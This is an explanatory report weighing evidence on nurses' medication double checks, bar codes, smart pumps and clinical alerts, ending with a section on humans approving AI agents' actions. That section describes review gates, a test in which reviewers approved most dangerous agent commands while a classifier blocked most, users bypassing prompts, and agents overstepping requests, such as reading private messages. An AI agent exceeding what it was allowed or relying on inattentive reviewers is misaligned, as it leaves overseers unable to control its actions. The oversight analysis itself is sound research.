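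The method of one of the weaker studies, a trial of insulin injections at a large American hospital, favoured double checking. Researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the units that double checked, and from patients' records in the units that did not. Because nurses report few of their errors, double checking would have appeared to reduce errors even if it did nothing. The apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

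The most favourable result for double checking came from an adult hospital in Finland, where observers watched 32 nurses give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error (doses with an error divided by doses without one) were 56% lower for double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72). But the study did not define a double check, and it did not assign which doses would be checked, so the checked and unchecked doses may have differed in other ways.

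The remaining good study was a simulation. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices counts it and the Finnish study as favourable to double checking, according to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. The 2019 review counted only the Finnish one, because the simulation was too small to give a clear answer.

### Planted errors

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation. They randomly assigned 21 pairs to double check a patient's drug and 22 to use a single check. They planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug.

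Of the 21 pairs who double checked, 7 caught the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. All 21 caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check group. Double checking looks useful here, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse rushed her colleague or reassured her when she had rightly raised a doubt.

The true effect is hard to judge from so few pairs. For the wrong dose, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.9 to almost 28, a range that includes both no benefit and a very large one. The double-check group also gave insulin, which the hospital's policy already required two nurses to check, while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Any difference between the groups may therefore be due to nurses being more careful with insulin.

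In his doctoral thesis, *Medication errors in children*, Alsulami (2013) tested 21 nurses at a children's hospital in Derby, England, both alone and with a colleague. The test included planted problems, such as prescribing errors and drugs that the patient should not have had. Nurses caught 49 of 76 problems (64%) alone and 37 of 42 (88%) in pairs, and took about the same time either way. Testing the same nurses in both conditions is fairer than comparing two groups who may differ in skill, but Alsulami recorded the results himself and knew which nurses were working in pairs.

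### What nurses do on real wards

Nurses in a simulation know it is a test and have no other patients waiting. Alsulami also watched nurses give 2,000 real doses at the Derby hospital, where policy required a double check for every medicine. Nurses followed the policy at least 90% of the time for most steps of the check. They calculated the dose independently only 30% of the time, although working separately helps most at this step.

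The nurses were mostly unaware of these gaps. When Alsulami gave them a questionnaire, 40 of the 48 who returned it said they knew exactly what the policy involved, but only one wrote a complete definition. Nearly all said they could follow it equally well on weekdays and at weekends, but he observed a significant difference. Only 40% of the nurses given the questionnaire completed it, and the others may have known the policy better or worse.

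Johanna Westbrook, who led the comparison of audits and incident reports at two Australian hospitals, also led a larger observational study. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) urges hospitals to stop requiring double checks and relies heavily on two studies by her own team.

In 2016 the team's observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The observers wrote down the drug, dose and rate without seeing the order, and noted how any second nurse did the check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double checked then compared these notes with the patients' charts.

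The hospital required an independent double check for about 69% of the doses and let nurses decide whether to double-check the rest, which were mostly creams, vitamins, inhaled drugs and oral antibiotics.

| | Double check required | Nurse's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
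| No check, or an incomplete one | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, double checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, not double checked | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Nurses did almost all the required checks, but hardly any were independent. The policy set out each nurse's part step by step, included a flow chart, and told nurses not to share details of the medicine beforehand. The researchers thought that some nurses might not have read the policy, or that independent checks might be impractical on a busy ward.

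The observers defined independence strictly, so a check counted as primed if the first nurse named the drug, even when the second then did the whole calculation herself. The 92.5% counted as primed therefore range from a quick glance to a nearly independent check, and the study can't show whether the better ones caught more errors. With only 36 independent checks, it also can't show whether independence works.

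Among doses for which the hospital required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower for checked doses than for unchecked ones, after the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and wards. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the result is good evidence against a very large benefit but is compatible with a moderate one. The potential severity of the errors did not differ significantly between the two groups.

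The unchecked group was also small and may have been unusual. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes a study in which nurses deliberately skipped the check when they thought the risk was low or trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. If the Sydney nurses did the same, the 231 unchecked doses were easier to get right than the rest, and the comparison understates the benefit of double checking. But nurses who know they are being watched probably check more carefully than usual, which would make double checking look better than it is.

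Patient Safety Solutions objects that the Sydney hospital required double checks for so many doses that nurses probably came to treat them as a formality. It recommends double checks only for a few high-alert drugs and for situations where errors are very likely, such as calculations. The objection is fair for a hospital deciding whether to double check morphine alone. It is weaker for children's wards in general, because many hospitals require a double check for most or all children's doses.

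### Why the checks that nurses chose looked better

When nurses could decide whether to double check a dose, the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double checked. Most of the difference came from wrong doses, which occurred 17 times per 100 with a double check and 29 times per 100 without.

Westbrook's preferred explanation is clinical judgement. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure of a calculation gives her colleague something specific to look for and a reason to pay attention. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which supports this explanation.

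The difference could also come from which nurses and doses were involved. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, and they probably make fewer errors then anyway. The researchers adjusted for this, but not for how conscientious each nurse was, and a conscientious nurse may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, if nurses mainly asked for checks on difficult doses, those doses would have had more errors than the rest without a check, and the real benefit of checking would be larger than 29%.

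The confidence intervals for chosen and required checks overlap heavily, so the figures don't show that chosen checks work better. A rough calculation from those intervals suggests that a gap this wide would arise by chance about three times in ten if both kinds of check worked equally well. Almost all the chosen checks were primed too. If they did prevent errors, a primed check can sometimes help, and independence can't be the only thing that matters.

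### Time and cost

The observers timed the second nurse on 803 doses. She spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each, or 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs and 5.5 for others. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so the daily total was:

1,800 × 69.3% × 6.4 minutes = 133 hours

At the nurses' average hourly cost, this comes to about A$2.7 million a year for one 340-bed hospital. That figure doesn't include the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague or the interruption to the colleague's work. Westbrook now gives a higher estimate of about 300 hours a day for a children's hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses, and about A$5 million a day across Australia.

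Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, cite an American intensive care unit where double checking took the equivalent of one full-time nurse's hours. A hospital that stopped double checking would probably not employ fewer nurses, so most of the benefit would depend on how the nurses used the time saved. They might notice sooner that a child was getting worse, or give pain relief without waiting for a colleague.

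The nursing time needed to prevent one error depends greatly on what researchers count as an error. In Sydney, the doses that nurses chose to double check had 8 fewer errors per 100 than the others. If the checks caused the whole difference, each prevented error took a little over an hour of the second nurse's time, compared with about 20 hours in the 1992 trial. Sydney's observers counted every departure from the order, the instructions or hospital policy, including many minor ones, while the 1992 trial included only errors that appeared in a chart or a report.

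### A trial of independent checks

Nurses rarely check independently on the wards, so Westbrook's team ran a simulation that required them to. The results, published in March 2026, are the best available evidence on independent double checks.

In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in pairs in 41 two-hour sessions. In each session, they did single checks and independent double checks of sets of medicines with planted errors. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. Nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to catch an error.

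Independent double checks caught 77.7% of errors (95% confidence interval 72.9% to 81.9%), and single checks caught 66.3% (60.9% to 71.4%). After adjustment, the catch rate was 11% higher with double checks. Double checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

Double checks helped only experienced nurses, whose catch rate rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference small enough to be chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a gap this large between the two groups would appear less than 1% of the time if experience made no difference to the effect of double checks.

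When checking alone, the less experienced nurses did better than their senior colleagues. This result is awkward for hospitals that see the second check mainly as protection against junior nurses' mistakes. The less experienced nurses may have done better because they took less for granted or had trained more recently, but the trial did not test these explanations.

The researchers also found signs of social loafing when they compared how many errors nurses caught alone with how many the same nurses caught as the first checker in a pair. Less experienced nurses did 26% better alone. Westbrook writes that, overall, individual nurses were 10% less likely to catch an error when working in pairs, though a pair still caught more errors between them than one nurse did. Loafing is a likely explanation for the drop, but the trial didn't measure effort, so there could be others, such as the longer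 procedure tiring or distracting people.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes a similar pattern in aviation, where two-person teams in two experiments caught no more autopilot failures than people working alone.

The 66.3% and 77.7% figures probably don't apply to a real ward. The researchers planted more than one error for every two doses, and people find errors more easily when errors are common. Nurses also overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent double checks were not feasible on busy wards.

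### How far pairs fell short of the prediction

A nurse working alone in the 2026 trial missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' misses were independent, a pair should have caught:

1 − 0.337 × 0.337 = 88.6%

Pairs caught 77.7% of the errors, so adding the second nurse produced about half the predicted gain. She was expected to catch two-thirds of the errors a single nurse would miss, but she caught about one-third. Random variation is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Even if the single nurse's true catch rate were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the predicted rate for pairs would be 84.7%, which is above the confidence interval for the rate observed in pairs.

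The same calculation for the smaller simulations gives different results.

| Simulation | One nurse caught | Predicted for two | Pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong drug | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| Alsulami, all planted problems | 64% | 87% | 88% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| 2026 trial, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
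| 2026 trial, experienced nurses | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

In the two smaller simulations, pairs matched or beat the prediction. Nurses who talk through a doubt can do better than two people working separately. However, the study by Douglass and colleagues had only about 20 pairs in each group and used different drugs, and the pairs in Alsulami's study had only 42 chances to catch a problem. The 2026 trial is much larger and deserves more weight.

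Its experienced nurses came close to the prediction, but the less experienced ones were far below it. Pairs of less experienced nurses caught 67%, while a single one caught 73%. Dependence alone can't explain this drop, because a pair should still catch 73% even if the second nurse missed everything the first one missed. Either the less experienced nurses caught less because they were sharing the task, or the drop was chance. The rows for these two groups are also rougher than the row for all nurses, because they rest on the assumption that both nurses in a pair had similar experience.

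For all nurses together, the nuclear handbook's formula for high dependence predicts that pairs would catch 77.5%, almost exactly what they did catch. The match is probably partly luck, since the handbook's values came largely from judgement. But it suggests that two nurses who follow a strict independent procedure may still be far from independent.

But the shortfall doesn't prove that the nurses influenced each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that half the planted errors are easy and half are hard, and that a nurse alone catches 95% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones. Her average is 66.5%, close to the real figure. Two nurses working independently would catch 99.8% of the easy errors and 61.6% of the hard ones, or about 81% overall. In this example, most of the gap between 88.6% and 77.7% comes from differences in how hard the errors are to catch,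 and separating the nurses further would not reduce that part of the gap.

Loafing could also explain part of the gap. If each nurse in a pair caught about 60% of errors instead of 66.3%, two independent checks would catch 84%.

The calculation also assumes that a pair got credit when either nurse caught the error. The results fit this assumption. Pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone, even though first checkers caught fewer, so the 77.7% must include errors that only the second nurse caught. If the trial also required the pair to correct the error, it would have counted a miss when one nurse raised a doubt and the other dismissed it. Part of the shortfall would then come from how the nurses settled disagreements rather than from failing to notice errors.

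### Dropping the requirement

A few hospitals have stopped requiring double checks and studied the effects. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024) compared single and double checks of high-alert drugs in an American unit. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, double checking made no difference to the number of medication errors staff reported. Westbrook adds that deaths and length of stay did not increase when the unit dropped the requirement.

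This is reassuring but weak evidence. Staff report only a small share of errors, so the number of reports could stay the same while errors increased. Deaths and length of stay in intensive care depend mostly on how ill the children are. A cancer centre in Singapore dropped its mandatory checks after failing to make them independent, and staff then reported four errors a year, down from six to eight. These numbers are too small to show much, and they also come from incident reports.

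The errors that hospitals most want to prevent are the hardest to study because they are rare. Only about 1% to 4% of medication administration errors harm the patient, and far fewer kill. Suppose that a fatal mistake happens once in 100,000 doses and that dropping the second check doubles the risk. In 38,000 doses, the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, but the most likely number would be zero either way. A hospital could reasonably keep the check for its most dangerous drugs even though no study has shown that it prevents deaths. For opioids, the second nurse also makes theft harder, which studies of errors don't measure.

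Fylan and colleagues are preparing a better test in England. Their protocol, dated June 2026, describes a 12-month study of six clinical services at three NHS trusts. A single check will become the default for medicines that the hospital's own policy required two nurses to check, and the software will no longer require a second signature. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can ask a colleague about a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation, without doing the whole check together. Observers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change, so the researchers won't have to rely on incident reports alone.

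The study has no control group and is meant to find out whether a randomised trial would be practical. It excludes cancer services because they have their own checking procedures, so even a successful trial may not settle whether nurses should double check chemotherapy.

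## Better checks and safeguards that need no second person

Despite these results, ISMP argues that a few good double checks would be worth the time, but that hospitals do too many and do them badly. Other safeguards, such as bar codes and dose limits in pumps, don't depend on a colleague's attention, though staff can bypass most of them.

### The case for a few good checks

ISMP published its position on double checks in June 2019. It defended that position in September, after the systematic review of 13 studies found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP objects that more than half of those studies covered all kinds of medicine. Only two tested double checks on selected high-alert drugs, the use ISMP recommends.

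ISMP also notes that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with a double check. If double checking had no effect and each study were equally likely to come out either way, all seven would favour it by chance only once in 128 times. But a shared bias can also make studies agree, and several of these relied on staff to report their own errors. Johanna Westbrook's team counted only four of the seven as showing a benefit, presumably because the differences in the other three were small enough to be due to chance.

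ISMP argues that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Both studies that found 95% examined pharmacy work, not nurses at the bedside. In Westbrook's 2026 simulation, a second nurse caught only about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed. At that detection rate, an error rate of 10% would fall to about 6.7%.

### Choosing what to check

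ISMP doesn't recommend double checks for all high-alert drugs or for all children. It advises hospitals not to keep a check merely because they have always done it, and to consider:

- which drugs and steps could do the most harm if someone made an error, such as opioids, insulin, heparin or chemotherapy given into a vein;
- what the check is meant to catch, and what the checker must look at to catch it;
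- whether a second person is the best way to catch it;
- which other safeguards already cover the same risk.

A child's morphine infusion easily meets the first criterion. If the hospital is mainly worried about the wrong syringe, ISMP would prefer a bar-code scanner to a second nurse. If the hospital is worried about a misprogrammed pump or a misconnected line, a second nurse at the bedside may be the best choice.

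ISMP gives an example from chemotherapy, where doses depend on the patient's body surface area. A hospital might find that the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate or confirm this number, while nobody checks that the drug is due on that day of the treatment plan. Replacing one of these checks with a check of the treatment plan would catch more errors without taking more time.

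When no colleague is free, people can usefully recheck their own work hours or days later, although they are better at finding other people's errors. This might suit a pharmacist preparing tomorrow's doses, but a nurse starting an infusion now can't wait that long.

### Would nurses do fewer checks properly?

Westbrook's team doubts that hospitals can get nurses to check independently on a large scale, because hardly any did so in Sydney despite a detailed policy. The team thinks more training, the usual response, may not help if busy wards make independent checks impractical.

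This is a strong objection to double checking most doses, but ISMP opposes that too. The two sides disagree about whether nurses would check independently if they had only a few checks to do. The available evidence is not encouraging. Nurses in Sydney hardly ever checked independently even when they chose to double check a dose, though most of those medicines were low-risk and gave them little reason to be strict. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with a drug of the kind ISMP would still double check, found that staff typically completed one of the seven steps and that fewer than half checked the dose. A hospital that cuts the number of double checks would therefore still need to watch how nurses do the rest.

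*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, appears to contradict ISMP's advice more directly, but it does not establish that fewer checks cause more errors. Units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. If fewer checks were the cause, units with no second check should have reported the most errors, but they did not report significantly more than units that checked every drug. Units that choose their checks carefully may also be more willing to report errors, and the survey did not adjust for other differences between units.

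### What a checklist can and can't do

ISMP recommends checklists that name the exact details to compare. It cites a 2010 simulation in which ten nurses from a chemotherapy unit each checked 14 pumps that a colleague, played by an actor, had programmed. They used the unit's existing checklist for half the pumps and a revised one for the rest, while actors playing patients interrupted them.

The existing checklist had a note at the top about checking the patient's wristband but did not list this as a step. Nurses using it caught 15% of the cases in which the drug was for a different patient. The revised checklist included a step to compare the name and record number on the wristband with those on the drug label, and nurses using it caught 80%.

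Both checklists specified which pump settings to read, and nurses caught 80% to 90% of the programming errors with either one. Both lists gave only a general instruction to compare the label with the doctor's order. Nurses caught 45% of the mismatches with the old list and 60% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. They caught none of the orders that were wrong for the patient, even though the new list told them to stop and ask whether the order made sense.

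The researchers had also tried to make the check more independent by rearranging the list so that the second nurse would copy the settings from the pump before she saw the order. This didn't improve detection of programming errors. The researchers realised afterwards that she could still see what she expected to see when she compared her completed list with the order, so they had only moved the problem to a later step.

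Ten nurses from one unit are a small sample, but a rise from 15% to 80% is large, and the reason for it is easy to understand. The failure to catch bad orders is a problem for ISMP's advice, because ISMP wants the checker to judge whether the drug and dose suit the patient as well as compare labels. The researchers suggested separating these two tasks. A hospital could ask a pharmacist to judge the order before the drug leaves the pharmacy, although in the dalteparin case a pharmacist reviewed and approved the order.

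### Bar codes

With bar-code scanning, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer compares both with the electronic order and warns the nurse if they don't match. Pharmacists in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* said that scanning saved time because it could replace a colleague's check that they had the right drug.

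In the best-known study, *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), observers watched staff at an American teaching hospital give 14,041 doses. Excluding doses given early or late, the error rate was 11.5% on units without the bar-code system and 6.8% on units with it. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%, or one fewer for every 67 doses. Errors in copying out orders fell from 6.1% to zero.

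This is much stronger evidence than most studies of double checking provide, because observers counted errors directly and the sample was large. But the researchers did not assign units at random, and the hospital introduced electronic medication records together with the scanners, so scanning alone may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also measured potential harm rather than actual injuries.

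Scanning helps less when nurses work around it. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, observed 5,793 administrations in Dutch hospitals and found workarounds in 66% of them. Often nurses did not scan anything, or could not scan the patient because the wristband was missing. The odds of an error were three times as high with a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Busy shifts may explain some of this link, since they could cause both workarounds and errors. Also, 78% of the errors were missed doses. If observers recorded a forgotten dose as unscanned, it would count as both an error and a workaround, which would create part of the link.

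A manager who looks only at the scanning rate can overlook these problems. In ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026), hospitals described nurses scanning a substitute bar code, such as an image found online, instead of the one on the product. Some nurses thought the scanner's beep meant that the drug was correct, when it meant only that the scanner had read the code. Others bypassed the scanner and selected the first reason on the screen, "scanner broken", which made it hard for the pharmacy to find the bar codes that didn't work. Only 53% of the 93 respondents said their hospital had fully adopted steps to prevent substitute scanning.

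### Dose limits in pumps

A "smart" infusion pump contains a list of drugs with a permitted range of doses for each. If a nurse programmes a dose outside a soft limit, the pump warns her but lets her continue. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, at a hard limit she has to change the dose or stop using the safety software. An overdose is therefore still possible if she stops using the software.

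For the 20 kg child on morphine, scanning and dose limits catch different errors. The table applies if the pump has a hard limit of 40 micrograms per kilogram per hour and the nurse enters the dose by weight.

| Error | Bar-code scan | Dose limit in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recorded the weight as 44 kg | Misses it, because the drug and patient match the order | Misses it, because the dose per recorded kilogram is still 10 |
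| The doctor ordered 100 micrograms per kilogram | Misses it, because the syringe matches the order | Stops it |
| The nurse picked up the 50 mg syringe | Catches it if the order specifies the strength | Misses it, because the pump calculates the dose for the weaker syringe |
| The nurse set the pump to milligrams | Misses it | Stops it |

Neither catches the wrong weight, so somebody still has to look at the child or weigh her again.

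Findings on how much smart pumps reduce errors vary widely. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites one study that found 80% fewer infusion errors and another that found 70% fewer, though the second is less reliable because it counted reports. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a survey of a whole hospital that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. The researchers estimated that smart pumps unconnected to other systems would have prevented only one of these errors. An unconnected pump can't detect that a nurse has entered the wrong patient's rate if that rate is within the pump's limits.

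A pump that receives the order directly from the patient's record could catch more errors, because the nurse wouldn't type in the settings. In *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023) describe one health system that made this work, but write that US hospitals have generally implemented it poorly.

### Pre-mixed doses and connectors that don't fit

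If a pharmacy or manufacturer supplies a dose ready to give, the nurse can't make a mistake in diluting it. The form of a dose can also prevent staff from giving a drug by the wrong route. Vincristine, a cancer drug meant for injection into a vein, is usually fatal if injected into the fluid around the spine. AHRQ PSNet's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024) lists diluting it in a small bag among the recommended practices. Staff give spinal injections with a syringe, so they are much less likely to give a bag of fluid that way by mistake.

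In ISMP's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said their hospital made full use of ready-to-give doses for injection into a vein. Others blamed cost and shortages for limiting use, and some noted that these products often aren't ready to give to children, whose doses vary with weight. The survey didn't measure how many errors these products prevent. Pre-mixing can also move an error to a different step. With the London hospital's pharmacy-filled morphine syringes, for example, a nurse could pick up the wrong strength.

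Incompatible connectors physically prevent some errors. A syringe made for oral medicines doesn't fit an injection line, whereas the standard Luer fitting joins many kinds of syringe and tubing. An ISMP newsletter (2025) reported that someone injected a drug meant for the skin because it was in a Luer syringe.

The connector helps only if staff choose the right syringe. In the *Opioid Room of Horrors* simulation, 65% of participants used the violet syringe intended for oral drugs, and 7% injected the oral drug under the skin. The argument for these connectors is based more on how they work and on individual accidents than on measured reductions in harm.

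### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Prescribing software can warn a doctor that a patient is allergic to a drug or that two drugs may interact. Unlike the software, the doctor reading these warnings gets tired. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% for drug interaction alerts.

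Overriding an alert is often correct. Opioids triggered more than half of the allergy alerts, and the most common recorded reaction was itching, which opioids often cause in people who aren't allergic to them. More worryingly, clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. People who dismiss so many warnings may stop distinguishing between them, which is also a risk with approval prompts for AI agents.

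Doctors pay more attention to alerts that are narrower or harder to dismiss. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the software warned about certain painkillers only if a patient's genes affected how the body broke them down. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts, but only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before.

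*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compared three levels of alert at one hospital. Mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital reserved the mandatory level for under 3% of its alerts. If it had made every alert mandatory, doctors would probably have looked for workarounds, and some patients would have waited longer for drugs they needed.

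### How good is the ranking of safeguards?

Several safety organisations publish their own version of the ranking from strong to weak remedies. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, which adapts a list from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, lists changes to buildings, simpler processes and devices that physically prevent an error among the stronger actions, and more staff, better software and fewer distractions among the intermediate ones. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* also ranks checklists as intermediate, and puts double checks among the weaker actions. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, asks in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each cause that investigators find.

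The ranking makes sense for extreme cases, such as removing a syringe from the ward versus reminding nurses to read its label. Bar-code scanning also has better evidence behind it than double checking. But the middle of the ranking is a poor guide to how well a given safeguard works. Software ranks above double checks, yet the reminders that intercepted 1% of prescriptions were software. AHRQ's top group also includes leaders' "tangible involvement" in safety alongside devices that block an error, although such involvement prevents nothing unless it leads to some other change.

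Researchers have questioned whether a ranking of safeguards from other industries suits health care. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* classified 42 safeguards that clinical teams had introduced. Thirty-five were administrative, the weakest kind in the ranking, and only one replaced a hazard with something safer. The study warned that hospitals could miss useful improvements if they chose safeguards by an unsuitable ranking. Some hospitals now aim for higher-ranked safeguards. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* describes a Canadian hospital group that wanted 30% of its recommendations to change systems, up from 16%. Reaching that target would show that its investigators were proposing different remedies, but not that fewer patients were harmed.

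## People approving what AI systems do

Doctors override nearly all allergy alerts from prescribing software. People who supervise AI agents get a similar stream of interruptions, but theirs are requests for permission to act.

### How a review gate works

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up space on a company's server. A typical gate works like this:

1. The agent looks through the server and picks a folder called "old-backups" to delete.
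2. Before the command runs, the surrounding software compares it with a list of rules. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a prompt.
3. Deletion isn't on the list, so the software pauses the agent and shows the engineer the command, often with the agent's explanation that nobody has opened the folder for a year.
4. The engineer approves or refuses.
5. If she approves, the software runs the command. If she refuses, the agent looks for another way to free up space or asks her what to do.

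An engineer who is asked to approve an AI agent's choice of folder to delete is doing a primed check, because she sees the choice and an argument for it before she has decided which folders the company could spare. Checking the work herself is also harder for her than for a second nurse, who can redo a morphine calculation in a minute. The engineer might have to repeat the agent's whole search to learn that the folder holds the only copy of last year's customer records.

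### One dangerous command each

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of its approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

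The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A classifier, an AI model that blocks commands it rates as dangerous, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why the classifier would replace most approval prompts for many of its customers from 14 August 2026. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk might read the prompts more carefully, though she might also be in more of a hurry. The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate, because people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who read them least.

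Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody can tell whether a seventh of them were careful and would have caught nearly all such commands, or whether every tester would catch about one in seven. A company could select good reviewers if the first explanation is right, but would have to change the approval step if the second is.

False alarms matter too, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, so the 89% figure may be slightly too high. But only a very large bias could account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

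In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people can't stay alert through constant prompts, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison doesn't rely on an artificial task, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

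### What the person adds to the classifier

A company might run the classifier and keep the human reviewer, hoping to combine the strengths of both. The published counts show how much that would have helped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Adding the human refusals brings the total to 943, or 89.6%.

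If people had been as good at catching the classifier's misses as at catching dangerous commands in general, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116, which is about 16. They refused 6, or 5.2%. A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Rearranging the nuclear handbook's formula, as Yang and Park did for their reactor data, gives the degree of dependence:

d = (c − N) / (1 − N) = (0.948 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.864) = 0.62

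Here c is the share of the classifier's misses that people also missed (110/116), and N is the share of all the dangerous commands that people missed (910/1,053). The result is above 0.5, the handbook's value for high dependence. It is only a rough estimate, because people caught 6 of the commands the classifier missed, and if they had caught 12, the result would have been about 0.27.

Some commands probably looked harmless to both the person and the classifier, just as some planted errors are hard for any nurse to catch. The person and the classifier presumably did not influence each other.

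In practice the reviewer might add less than 0.6 percentage points. Once a classifier has removed most of the dangerous commands, the remaining ones are much rarer among the safe commands, and people miss a larger share of things they rarely see. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if carefully reviewing a few changes works much better than clicking through prompts, and the test did not measure whether it does.

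### What approval rates can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. But if one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%, close to the 100% approved by someone who never reads. An approval rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a count of incident reports.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a larger piece of work. They read plans more critically than single commands. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the figure doesn't show that users catch 39% of dangerous plans.

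Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. These rules were often so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Dutch nurses who skipped the bar-code scan were bypassing a safeguard in much the same way, and interrupting people dozens of times a day probably encourages this.

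### When a third of the actions are wrong

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through an imaginary day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

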